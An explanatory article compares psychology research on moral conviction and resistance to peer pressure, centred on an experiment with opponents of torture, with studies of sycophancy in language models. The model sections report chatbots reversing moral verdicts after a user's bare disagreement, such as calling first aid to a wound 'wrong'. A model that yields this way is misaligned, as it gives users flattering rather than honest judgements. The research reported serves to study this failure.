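# Moral conviction and resistance to conformity in people and language models

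## Moral conviction, conformity and pushback defined

Moral conviction is a person's belief that one of their attitudes reflects their core sense of right and wrong. Since the early 2000s, social psychologists have studied whether people who hold an attitude with moral conviction conform less to a group that disagrees with them. Researchers who test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now run similar experiments. They ask a model for a moral verdict, have a user disagree, and record whether the verdict changes. The two groups of researchers use some of the same terms for different measurements.

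### A student among four supporters of torture

A student says in a questionnaire that she moderately opposes interrogating terrorist suspects with "stress techniques" such as sleep deprivation and waterboarding. Later she sits at a laboratory computer, believing that four other students are online with her and that the five of them will soon meet to discuss the issue and draft a joint statement. Before she gives her opinion, theirs appear on her screen about ten seconds apart: strong support, moderate support, slight support, strong support.

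Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) created this situation in *Opposing torture*. The four other students did not exist; a program displayed their answers. After answering, each participant clicked a button that supposedly disconnected them from the group, then gave their opinion again in private. All answers used a seven-point scale, scored from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

Suppose the student began at −2. Conformity means moving one's stated judgment toward that of a group, so an answer of −1 or +1 would count, and most participants did move in that direction. An answer of −2 would be non-conformity. Counter-conformity means moving further from the group because it disagrees, which here would require an answer of −3. A participant who began at −3 had no room to counter-conform on this scale. Other researchers study counter-conformity in behavior, asking whether people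 become more willing to speak out after learning that most of their peers disagree with them.

The private answer distinguishes public compliance from private acceptance. If the student tells the group +1 but returns to −2 after disconnecting, she has complied only in public. If she reports +1 both times, psychologists call this private acceptance. That term goes slightly beyond the data, because she gave her private answer moments after the public one and still expected to meet the group.

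Psychologists usually give two motives for conforming. People want the group to accept them and fear ridicule if they stand apart (normative influence). They also want to be right, so when they are unsure they treat other people's opinions as information (informational influence). The wish for acceptance should matter much less when nobody is watching, but someone who has learned something from the group has a reason to keep the new opinion in private.

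The torture experiment is modeled on the best-known conformity experiments, which Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Asch showed a group a line and asked each member in turn which of three other lines matched it in length. Only one member was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on selected trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant answered. People judging alone almost never erred, so Asch could attribute the participants' errors to the group. An answer about torture can't be checked by measurement, so when a student moves from opposition to support, she has changed her answer and perhaps her mind, but researchers can't show that she made a mistake.

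### What makes an attitude a moral conviction

In their review *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) treat moral conviction as something that people perceive in their own attitudes to a greater or lesser degree. It is a property of a person's attitude to a particular issue, not of the issue itself. The review criticises a study of the 2004 US presidential election that classified abortion and gay marriage as moral issues, and the Iraq war and the economy as non-moral ones, without asking voters how they saw them. This method would misclassify the attitude of a voter who regarded the invasion of Iraq as a crime.

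Two people can both want abortion to stay legal for different reasons. One simply wants a backstop against an unwanted pregnancy, while the other believes that forcing a woman to carry a pregnancy wrongs her. The first person holds the position as a preference and the second as a moral conviction. The moral weight people give an issue can also change over time. Smoking was once largely a matter of taste, but over the past 50 to 60 years more and more people have come to see it in moral terms. Abortion providers in the United States once advertised openly, and according to Skitka and colleagues, early restrictions there grew out of concerns about medical licensing and doctors' desire to keep out competition from midwives and homeopaths.

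Because conviction lies in how people see their own attitudes, researchers measure it by asking them. In 2003 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked participants how far they felt that their position on an issue was "based on strong personal principles", "morally correct" and "a moral stance", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much). In 2005 Linda Skitka's group used a single question, which asked how far people's feelings about the issue were connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". By 2009 the group had added a second, on whether those feelings were "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Its scale runs from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Aramovich and colleagues asked their students close variants of these two questions and averaged the answers, which correlated strongly (r = 0.75).

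These wordings capture slightly different attitudes. Almost anyone might call their own opinion morally correct if asked, and strong personal principles can be political or professional. The questions from Skitka's group come closer to the definition, though they too assume that people can report their own moral conviction. To support that assumption, the review cites research in which children as young as 39 months distinguished moral rules from conventions. This shows an early ability to tell kinds of rules apart, but it is less direct evidence that an adult who circles 4 rather than 3 is reporting a real difference in degree.

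A theory that distinguishes moral convictions from personal tastes and conventions uses two further terms for the effects convictions are supposed to have. Authority independence means judging an act wrong regardless of authorities, laws or rules. A moral mandate is an attitude that someone holds with strong moral conviction and treats as an obligation that overrides procedures and authorities.

Attitude strength is distinct from moral conviction. It refers to the properties that make an attitude durable, whether or not the attitude is moral, including certainty (how sure people are that their view is right), importance (how much the issue matters to them personally) and extremity (how far their position is from neutral). Aramovich and colleagues give the example of eating insects. A person may find the idea revolting and care a good deal about never doing it, without thinking it immoral.

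### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks one of these words or fragments, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model's answer to "was this wrong or acceptable?" is therefore one sample from a distribution of possible answers, and the model may give the opposite answer to the same question in a new conversation.

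Model certainty is a property of that distribution: how much probability the model puts on an answer, or how consistently it gives the same answer over repeated draws. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, read the probabilities directly. They asked for a last line consisting of "FINAL:" and a verdict, and compared the probability of "wrong" with that of "acceptable" in that slot. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models moral dilemmas and asked for a digit from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). They then computed

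P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ₇)]

where ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to digit i at the point where the answer begins. Dividing by the sum discards whatever probability went to other words and makes the seven values add up to one. The digit with the highest P is the model's position, and the height of that P indicates how certain the answer is.

Some companies do not release these numbers. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wang and Koch asked each question 20 times and used the share of each answer instead. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, also relied on repetition. They collected 21 answers from each of eleven commercial models to 240 short first-person accounts of everyday conduct. Where p is the share of draws for one of the two verdicts, their measure of closeness to an even split is

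u = 1 − |2p − 1|

The value of u is 0 when all 21 answers are identical and about 0.38 when four of them differ from the other 17. The measure is coarse near 0, because 21 identical answers are still consistent, at the 95% level, with a model that would give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

This is a different kind of certainty from the student's. She reports how sure she is, while researchers calculate how consistent a model's outputs are, and neither figure measures moral conviction.

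The distribution comes from training. In pretraining, developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. In post-training, they shape its replies, partly by showing it example answers and partly by having people compare replies and training the model toward the ones they prefer. Developers also write down how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic has published a constitution that sets out the values it would like its Claude models to have. Any of these stages may contribute to a model keeping its verdict under pressure.

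### Pushback, sycophancy and flip rate

Pushback is a user's message that disputes a model's answer or states the opposite view. Huang and Zhang tried several one-sentence versions, some asserting the opposite verdict ("I'm certain this was wrong") and others only challenging the answer ("Are you sure?"). A model may yield to one kind but not the other. When the user claimed to be fairly confident in the opposite verdict, the rate of changed answers rose by 38 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a mild challenge, it rose by 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

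In one transcript, the narrator pours water on a man's open wound to wash out bacteria. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 draws. The user then replied with one sentence, which gave no argument and said only that they had thought about it and were fairly confident the action was wrong. The model changed its final verdict to "wrong".

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move toward a user's stated view without being given a good reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the word more narrowly, for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition applies only when the truth is known, which is often not the case for moral verdicts. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition. Of the 106 experts they surveyed,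 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify.

One proposal in that literature compares the model with an ideally rational reasoner who has seen the same evidence, and counts only how much further the model shifts than the reasoner would. This method needs no answer key, but it requires deciding what a rational reasoner would do. Another person's bare disagreement is some evidence that one has overlooked something, so a small loss of confidence can be reasonable, though a complete reversal over an act of first aid is harder to defend. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, say that agreement is not a fault when the user is right, and reserve the term for agreement where the context calls for correction or resistance.

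The source of the tendency is less settled than it once looked. Sharma and colleagues attributed it in part to human ratings, because raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three collections of such ratings and found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Huang and Cai tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development and found that in most lines the models yielded to users before post-training began.

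The usual score is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after pressure. It is hard to interpret without the rate at which answers change when nobody objects. Huang and Cai wrote a first verdict into the conversation on the model's behalf and then had the user make a neutral remark. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, an openly published model, the average probability of abandoning that verdict was 0.46. If the flip rate under pushback had been 50%, the pushback would have accounted for only four percentage points. Huang and Cai therefore subtract the neutral rate, and Huang and Zhang subtract the rate from an identical conversation without the pushback sentence. The corrected effect can still be very large. When Hermes-3, another open model, was given an account in which the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, an opposing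 opinion raised its probability of abandoning the verdict written for it from 0.12 to 0.94.

Pushback only partly resembles the student's situation. It comes from one user rather than a group of peers, and the model has no obvious counterpart to her private answer, because a second reply in the same conversation still has the objection in its input, and a new conversation starts from the unchanged model with no trace of the exchange.

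Models don't flip on everything either. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up its verdict on the wound, but across all the accounts on which its 21 draws had agreed, the same sentence raised its flip rate by 17.5 points, so it kept most of those verdicts. Selective firmness here means holding some verdicts under pressure while giving up others under the same pressure. Differences in certainty could explain this pattern, although these verdicts were equally certain as measured by the 21 draws. The verdict's position on the scale may matter, or its subject, if developers trained the model to stand firm on it. Some of this firmness may also resemble moral conviction. The experiments on people mostly measured conviction itself, while most of those on models measured certainty, position or subject matter, so the two kinds of results are not directly interchangeable.

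## Why moral conviction should resist group pressure

The idea that moral conviction weakens conformity grew out of research on fairness. Psychologists had found that people generally accept a decision that goes against them if they consider the procedure fair. But people sometimes reject the result of a fair procedure. In the early 2000s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and her collaborators proposed that this happens because people can judge an outcome by their own sense of right and wrong, whatever they think of the authority that produced it. Skitka's group later extended the idea from authorities to groups of peers.

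### Moral mandates and the protection of values

Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, explain moral mandates in terms of personal identity. People want to see themselves as good, and they feel inauthentic when they act against their values. A moral mandate lets them affirm a value by taking a firm stand on a particular issue. People choose these stands selectively. Someone who cares deeply about the sanctity of life may express that value by opposing abortion and feel little need to oppose capital punishment. The same person could therefore be immovable on abortion but fairly easy to sway on capital punishment, even though the two issues are closely related.

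*Do the Means Always Justify the Ends* (Skitka, 2002) developed this into a value protection model, in which people defend their moral mandates against threats because the mandates express who they are. Skitka tested the model on abortion, civil rights and immigration. When political institutions posed no obvious threat to people's positions, the strength of their mandates was unrelated to how fair they thought the institutions' procedures were. But when the Supreme Court or a state referendum might go against them, the strength of their mandates, and not their earlier opinion of the institution's fairness, predicted how fair they found the procedure and the outcome, and whether they accepted the decision.

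Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen then tested the model on a real dispute, the custody of Elián González. The five-year-old was found off Florida after the boat carrying him from Cuba capsized and his mother drowned. His father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami both claimed him. After months of negotiation, federal officials seized him in a predawn raid, and several weeks later he returned to Cuba with his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national random sample of Americans some weeks before the raid, just after it, and on the day he left. According to Skitka and Houston's summary, the strength of people's moral mandate about the case best predicted how fair they later found the procedure and the outcome. Adding their pre-raid opinion of the government's fairness did not significantly improve the prediction.

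Such a survey can't rule out other differences between people with strong and weak mandates, so Skitka and Houston also ran experiments. In one, 136 students read a newspaper account of a man tried for murdering a young couple during a burglary. Some versions revealed that he had bragged to friends about the killings, others that a friend of his had, and the rest left his guilt unclear. The detective either behaved properly or lied to a magistrate to get a search warrant, and the trial ended in conviction or acquittal. Whether the verdict matched the man's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair students found the outcome. When students knew whether he was guilty, the detective's lie made no detectable difference. When they did not know, they rated the outcome at 1.04 after a proper investigation and −0.41 after an improper one, on a scale from −4 to +4. This difference was just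 short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The verdict also changed what students thought of the procedure. They rated the procedural fairness of the innocent man's trial at an average of 1.66 if it ended in acquittal and −2.21 if it ended in conviction. Skitka and Houston had predicted that people who see the wrong result would look for flaws in the process that led to it.

A second experiment, with 123 students, used a more extreme violation. The accused man died in every version, either executed after a proper trial or shot by a victim's father while on his way into court. Students who knew he was guilty rated his death about equally fair either way, and those who knew he was innocent rated it about equally unfair. The trial affected fairness ratings only when his guilt was unclear. In that case, the execution averaged 0.35 and the shooting averaged −1.29.

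The results of these experiments have another, less interesting explanation. A trial is partly a way to find out who is guilty, so a reader who already knows has less reason to care how well it worked. Skitka and Houston also inferred the students' mandates from the story the students had read. They checked that students thought justice required the guilty man's punishment, but did not ask the questions about core moral beliefs that Skitka's group adopted in 2005.

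### Preferences, conventions and moral imperatives

The usual version of this account is now a domain theory of attitudes, which draws on research by the developmental psychologists Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci. According to the theory, people experience their attitudes in three different ways.

| Domain | What the attitude rests on | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Personal taste | To oneself | Liking a particular kind of music |
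| Convention | A group's norms or an authority's rules | Within the group or jurisdiction | Driving on the right in the United States |
| Moral imperative | A sense of fundamental right and wrong | Everywhere, whatever the law | Holding that torture is wrong even where it is legal |

The domains describe how a person experiences an attitude, so values that researchers classify as moral may be conventional for the people who hold them. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues (2024) compared moral conviction with moral foundations theory, which defines a set of moral concerns in advance, including respect for authority. They concluded that the theory may better predict which side people take than whether they see their position as moral, and that the authority foundation may reflect convention.

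What a group's disagreement means to a person depends on the basis for the person's view. Someone with unusual taste in music can keep it whatever the majority likes. If a man bases his view of same-sex marriage on what his community believes, he loses his reason for it when he learns that the community has changed its mind, but a woman who holds the same view as a moral imperative still has her reason.

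The theory predicts that people experience their moral convictions as objectively true, universally applicable, independent of authority and obligatory. It also predicts that these convictions are strongly tied to emotion, resist change, and make people intolerant of those who disagree. Resistance to change is close to what a theory of conformity has to explain, so the explanation has to come from the other properties.

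People with stronger moral conviction about an issue also tend to see their position as objectively true and applicable to everyone. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis by G. Scott Morgan and Skitka of three studies covering 21 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants' ratings of their moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with how objectively true they considered their position and at 0.44 with how universally they thought it applied, each across more than 4,600 observations. Conviction still predicted both when the researchers controlled for measures of attitude strength. These correlations are large for attitude research, but conviction shared only about 25% of its variation with objectivity and 19% with universality, so some people may feel strongly that an issue is moral and be less sure that their answer is a fact.

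The link between moral conviction and emotion runs in both directions. In a study of skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, people with stronger moral convictions reacted more strongly, even after the researcher took the importance and extremity of their attitudes into account. In *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) followed an initial sample of 1,513 American voters through the autumn of 2012. They measured voters' feelings and moral conviction about the presidential candidates, and the harms and benefits voters expected if each candidate won. Feelings both preceded and followed changes in moral conviction, while beliefs about harm and benefit only followed them. If this holds for policy issues as well as candidates, a group that offers new facts about consequences may be addressing beliefs that grew out of the conviction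 but do little to support it.

### The argument for resistance

The theory leads to a prediction about groups by way of the two usual motives for conforming. The argument has four premises:

1. People conform mainly because they want a group's acceptance or because they treat its opinions as information.
2. People with a strong moral conviction do not want acceptance from those they judge morally wrong.
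3. They see no open question on which the group could inform them.
4. They would feel guilt or shame if they gave way.

People with a strong moral conviction should therefore conform less than people who hold the same opinion without the conviction. Skitka and colleagues cover the middle of this argument in only a sentence or two. They say that people with strong moral convictions prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree, and so have little desire to learn the right answer from them. The premise about guilt comes from the identity account and from research on political activism.

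The general claim about why people conform is the least controversial, though its list of motives may be incomplete. Someone may go along with a group to save time or avoid spoiling a meeting, without wanting the group's approval or trusting its judgment. Moral conviction might still make that person less willing to give way, because the issue would matter more to them than a smooth meeting, but the argument about acceptance and information would not explain this resistance.

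#### Acceptance from people who disagree

Moral conviction appears to reduce people's wish to be close to those who disagree with them. People with stronger moral convictions about an issue say they want more social distance from those on the other side, a result that holds in both the United States and China. They also sit farther from someone they are about to talk to if they believe that person disagrees with them.

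But people often want acceptance from friends who disagree with them. Most have relatives, colleagues or old friends whose company they value despite disliking their politics, and strangers in a laboratory don't represent these relationships well. People may also need acceptance for practical reasons, as when an employee thinks the managers are morally wrong but needs their goodwill to keep a job.

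A defender of the account can reply that it requires only a weaker wish for acceptance, which may still be strong. Research on mental effort offers some support for this. The link between conviction and intolerance is stronger when people are under mental load and weaker when they are in a mindful state, which suggests that the urge to pull away is fairly automatic and that people can restrain it. But the reply implies that conviction protects less well against friends than against strangers, and friends are most often in a position to apply pressure. It also allows that someone may agree aloud to protect a friendship and privately keep the old opinion. The setting of the torture experiment that Aramovich and colleagues ran was favourable to the premise, because the four supposed students were strangers on a screen.

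#### Whether the group has anything to teach

The premise about information assumes that people experience their moral convictions as objectively true. Someone who takes it as a fact that torture is wrong will think that four people who support it are mistaken, and so has no reason to consult them.

Felt objectivity can also support the opposite conclusion. Other people's judgments are useful evidence about matters of fact, which is why an unsure witness asks what others saw, but nobody needs them to know whether they like coffee. A person who believes that moral questions have true answers should, if anything, take widespread disagreement more seriously than someone who considers them matters of taste.

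People with a moral conviction may often regard the answer as obvious as well as objective, and so discount anyone who gets it wrong. But this explanation relies on certainty, which is a different property from conviction. A woman might believe that assisted suicide raises a grave question of right and wrong without knowing which side is right. Her feelings about the issue are closely connected with her moral beliefs, yet she has every reason to listen to others, perhaps more than someone who finds the issue unimportant. The premise that people with moral convictions discount those who disagree is therefore most plausible when they are also certain. Researchers who want to attribute resistance to group pressure to conviction have to separate it from certainty. Whether they can do so is part of a longer dispute about whether conviction is anything more than a strong attitude.

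A narrower problem is that many moral verdicts depend on ordinary facts. A student may oppose sleep deprivation in interrogations partly because she thinks it produces false confessions, and a group could inform her about that without changing her view of right and wrong.

#### Guilt at giving way

Guilt makes giving in feel worse but, unlike the other factors in this argument, doesn't weaken either motive for conforming. According to Skitka and Houston, people value the self-respect they get from meeting their moral standards, and will sometimes make great sacrifices to defend those standards.

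The closest evidence comes from studies of activism. Morgan studied people's intentions to act during a strike by graduate assistants, a campaign to unionise university faculty, and a dispute over compulsory tests for graduation. In all three cases, a sense of obligation helped to explain why people with stronger moral convictions intended to do more. Anticipated pride helped to explain this in only one case, and anticipated regret about not taking part didn't help in any. A later study by Skitka and others found a role for both pride and regret. The evidence for obligation is therefore more consistent than the evidence for anticipated regret.

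None of these studies measured how guilty people feel when they yield to a group. Staying away from a picket line is a clear failure to act, while moving one point on a seven-point scale in front of strangers is easy to excuse as politeness or open-mindedness. The identity account also suggests a way to escape the guilt. Skitka and Houston think holding one moral position may be enough to persuade people that they are good, so someone who yields on torture might recover some self-respect by remembering a firm stand on abortion.

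A sense of obligation could also explain resistance to group pressure, even without guilt. People with stronger convictions report feeling they have less choice in decisions related to the issue, and a person who feels bound to a position may hold it without first imagining how bad it would feel to abandon it. Obligation could also lead people to speak up against the group as well as keep their own position. But the studies of obligation measured what people intended to do for a cause, so it is an inference that obligation would lead them to disagree publicly with peers.

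### Reactions to the Supreme Court

Much of the early evidence for the account concerns authorities. Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle studied how Americans reacted to *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the 2006 US Supreme Court decision that upheld the states' power to decide whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. They planned to survey a nationally representative panel more than once, with additional respondents from Oregon, according to the grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding. This design let them compare people's views of the Court before the ruling with their reactions afterwards.

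Skitka and colleagues report that the strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether they found the decision fair and accepted it. Their earlier views of the Court's legitimacy and fairness were weaker predictors. Opponents with strong convictions called the ruling unfair and did not regard it as binding, while supporters with strong convictions took the opposite view. The effect was independent of how religious people considered their position. A later study found the same pattern after the Court ruled that laws against same-sex marriage were unconstitutional.

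People with moral convictions may distrust an authority before it has decided anything. In *Gut Reactions*, Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) asked a nationally representative sample of 727 adults whether they trusted the Supreme Court to make the right decision about assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions trusted the Court less (β = −0.10), and people with stronger religious faith trusted it more (β = 0.11). On average, people one standard deviation higher in conviction were a tenth of a standard deviation lower in trust, after adjusting for age, education, gender, income, religiosity and the direction and strength of their position. The effect is small but reliable in a sample of this size.

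Skitka's earlier study asked a different question and found that mandates were unrelated to the perceived fairness of institutions that posed no threat. Wisneski and his co-authors asked about a decision on the very issue people cared about, and the prospect of a court settling that issue may be enough of a threat to explain why the two results seem to conflict.

They also timed the answers and found that people with stronger convictions answered the trust question faster (β = −0.10). The researchers took this as a sign of a gut reaction, since carefully weighing conscience against legal authority should take longer. But fast answers could equally come from people who had thought the matter through years before and remembered their conclusion.

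In 2008, the psychologists Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler disputed the claim that convictions override procedure. Skitka and Mullen defended their analysis in a reply, *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (2008), but accepted that people's earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict their later views of it, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome. So convictions seem to reduce the influence of an authority's reputation but don't always remove it.

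Even a much larger effect would not show that conviction protects people from group pressure. These surveys asked respondents whether the Court was trustworthy and whether its ruling was fair and binding. A conformity study would measure whether their own opinions about assisted suicide moved toward other people's. A woman could reject the ruling and still soften her position after dinner with friends who support it, or she could accept the ruling as binding and never change her mind about assisted suicide.

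The social situation also differs, because survey respondents face no ridicule from the justices and have no hope of joining their company, so the wish for acceptance hardly matters. An opponent of assisted suicide may also belong to a church or town where nearly everyone opposes it. Denouncing the Court is popular there, so that person can reject a distant authority while conforming closely to the neighbours. The Court studies support the idea that people with moral conviction have their own standard for judging outcomes, but researchers have to put them in a group that disagrees to learn whether they keep to it among peers.

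### The same independence in good and bad causes

Skitka and her colleagues have warned from early on that this independence can do harm as well as good, and in 2009 Skitka and Morgan called a moral state of mind a "double-edged sword" in the title of a book chapter. One possible benefit is that it protects people from bad authorities. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and he concluded that few people can resist an authority that asks them to violate basic moral standards. Skitka and colleagues object that Milgram never asked participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. Their account predicts that those who did were more likely to refuse, but his results can't test this without that measurement.

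Their opening example is Greta Thunberg, who began a school strike alone outside the Swedish parliament in the summer of 2018 and described it as a moral responsibility. By the following March, an estimated 1.6 million students in 124 countries had walked out of school. Larger studies also link moral conviction to political action. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about it did more political campaigning and volunteer work on behalf of refugees. Across 21 data sets with 39,085 cases, moral conviction predicted voting and activism about equally well on the left and the right.

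Moral conviction can also lead people to excuse or commit wrongdoing. In the experiment with the shooting outside the courthouse, students who knew that the accused was guilty saw little difference between an execution and a murder. Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, tested actual behaviour. They told people about a legal decision that agreed with their moral convictions, opposed them or had nothing to do with them, and handed out a pen with the final questionnaire. More people stole the pen after reading a decision that opposed their convictions than after one that agreed with them. In a review of this research, Skitka and colleagues conclude that people will tolerate almost any means, including lying and violence, if it brings about an end they consider moral.

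Under this account, people who are wrong can show the same independence as people who are right. Refusing to defer might help someone disobey a cruel order, but it can also lead someone to ignore a fair court or excuse a killing. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) gives political polarization and the rejection of science and technology as its two main examples of moral convictions that impede social progress. Someone who disagrees with scientists and refuses to learn from their evidence may stay wrong.

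## Experiments that measured conviction and then applied pressure

Few researchers have measured how strongly people moralise an issue and then confronted them with peers who disagree. The torture experiment is the most direct test, because its participants gave their opinions to what they believed was a live group. People with stronger convictions conformed less, but the typical participant still shifted a long way toward the group's view. The other main experiments come from Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues in Australia, who told students what most of their peers thought and asked how willing they were to act on their own views. Students with strong convictions said that opposition would make them more outspoken, but it did not when they had a chance to speak out under their own names.

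### Opponents of torture in a group of supporters

Aramovich and colleagues recruited 170 introductory psychology students, who took part for course credit. The students first filled in a questionnaire about their position on torture, how certain they were of it, how important it was to them, and how much it reflected their moral and their religious convictions. They came to the laboratory at least 24 hours later, according to Novak and Skitka (2025) in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*.

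The analysis included only students who opposed torture. The researchers excluded students without an opinion because they wanted to see whether people would abandon a position they already held. They also excluded supporters of torture because there were too few to analyse, although a 2009 poll had found that 52% of Americans thought torture was justified in interrogations of suspected terrorists.

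The researchers took several steps to make the group seem real. Four to ten students attended each session and sat in neighbouring cubicles. The experimenter told them that the study was about technology and group decisions, that other students were taking part in a second room, and that their group might include people from either room. Five minutes into the instructions, the experimenter pretended to phone the other room to agree a starting time. Each student then typed their initials and always answered last, after seeing four other sets of answers.

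In one version, all four of the invented students supported torture. In the other, the third student expressed slight opposition instead of slight support, which gave the participant one mild ally. The researchers excluded seven participants who suspected that the group was not real, leaving 163. The rest seem to have found the situation convincing. One wrote, "I felt my face change because I disagreed with them."

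On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), participants went from somewhat more than moderate opposition to torture on the questionnaire (an average of −2.28) to near neutrality, both in front of the group (−0.20) and in private (−0.23). In front of the group, 80% of participants expressed less opposition to torture than they had on the questionnaire, 17% gave the same answer, and 2% expressed more opposition. The spread of answers also grew, with the standard deviation rising from 0.76 to 1.69, as some students held their position and others crossed into support.

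More than 2% of participants might have moved away from the group if the scale had been longer. Every participant started at −1, −2 or −3, and the published average and standard deviation imply that about 47% started at −3, 34% at −2 and 19% at −1. Those at −3 were already at the end of the scale and could not express more opposition. Of the remaining 86 or so, only three or four became more opposed.

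### How much difference conviction made

The researchers used multiple regression to separate conviction from other influences. This method estimates how strongly one variable predicts an outcome among people who are alike on the others. They entered five predictors first and then added moral conviction. The table shows how many points the expected answer changed on the seven-point scale for each one-point increase in a predictor. A minus sign means people who scored higher on that predictor stayed closer to opposition, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

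| Predictor | Answer to the group | Private answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.78* | 0.73* |
| Certainty | −0.19 | −0.26* |
| Importance | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Religious conviction | 0.20* | 0.17 |
| One ally in the group | −0.86* | −0.81* |
| Moral conviction, added last | −0.32* | −0.32* |

Suppose two students start from the same position, with equal certainty, importance and religious conviction, and face the same group. One scores 2 out of 5 for moral conviction and the other scores 5. Their scores differ by three points, so the expected difference in their answers is 3 × 0.32 = 0.96, or about one step on the scale, such as from "slightly oppose" to "moderately oppose".

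A single ally made almost as much difference (0.86), even though the ally opposed torture only slightly and three other people supported it. Two students' conviction scores would have to differ by about 2.7 points to make as much difference as the ally did. Few pairs of students were that far apart, since the average score was 3.71 with a standard deviation of 1.02. Students one standard deviation apart in conviction would differ by only a third of a point in their answers.

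The model also roughly predicts where these two students would end up. If they are average in every other respect, the student with a conviction score of 2 is expected to give the group an answer of about +0.35, just on the side of support, and the student with a score of 5 an answer of about −0.61. Both started at −2.28, so the first moves about 2.6 points and the second about 1.7. The strongest conviction the questionnaire could record therefore reduces the expected movement by about a third compared with a score of 2, and a student who firmly opposed torture still ends up between neutral and slightly opposed.

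Moral conviction explained 2% of the variation in answers, on top of the 24% explained by the other predictors. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval for its effect of about −0.62 to −0.02, so the three-point difference in conviction could correspond to nearly two points on the answer scale or almost nothing.

Students with stronger convictions were also less likely to move from opposition to uncertainty or support. Conviction had about the same effect whether or not the student had an ally, though a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

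Religious conviction had the opposite effect in public. Among students who were alike on the other measures, those who tied their opposition more closely to their religious beliefs moved slightly further toward the group. This may be a product of adjusting for those measures, since religious conviction alone was not significantly correlated with the answers. But the result fits the earlier survey, in which trust in the Supreme Court was higher among people with more religious faith and lower among those with more moral conviction. It gives some reason to treat religious and moral conviction as distinct.

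Moral conviction appears to have partly protected people against group pressure. Novak and Skitka make a stronger claim, citing the torture experiment and Hornsey's work as evidence that moral convictions are "relatively uninfluenced by fellow group members". That is hard to reconcile with an average shift of two points among students whose conviction scores were mostly above the middle of the scale.

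### What the torture experiment can't settle

Aramovich and colleagues chose which students had an ally but couldn't control how strong their convictions were, so students with strong convictions may have differed in other ways that made them more resistant to pressure. For example, someone who had read about interrogation or argued about it with friends might feel more strongly that torture is wrong and also have an answer ready for people who support it. The researchers adjusted for certainty, importance, religious conviction and starting position, but not for knowledge, past arguments or general stubbornness.

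The result also depends on comparing students who started from the same position. Students with stronger convictions tended to start further from the group, so they had further to move back. Without adjusting for starting position, the published correlations imply that conviction had almost no relation to movement (r of about −0.08, indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 163). The adjustment is standard and probably right here, because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. But because the result depends on it, the experiment does not support the simpler claim that people with strong convictions changed their answers much less than everyone else.

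#### No comparison without pressure

Every participant saw a group in which at least three of the four other members supported torture. Participants always saw other people's opinions before answering the question a second time, so the experiment can't show how much their answers would have changed without seeing them.

Some change would be likely. A student who fills in a questionnaire after seeing an upsetting news report may choose −3, then return to a more usual −2 the following week. When researchers select people for being on one side of a scale, such fluctuations tend to move the group's average back toward the middle, which is called regression toward the mean. People may also give a more moderate opinion when they expect a discussion, whatever the others think. In the laboratory, the middle of the scale was labelled "uncertain" instead of "neither support or oppose", and some students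 may have found "uncertain" easier to choose.

These effects probably explain only a small part of the shift. So few students supported torture that leaving them out can't have changed the average much, and ordinary fluctuation would not turn a strongly opposed group into a neutral one. Having an ally also made a difference of 0.86 points, which shows that students were responding to the opinions on the screen.

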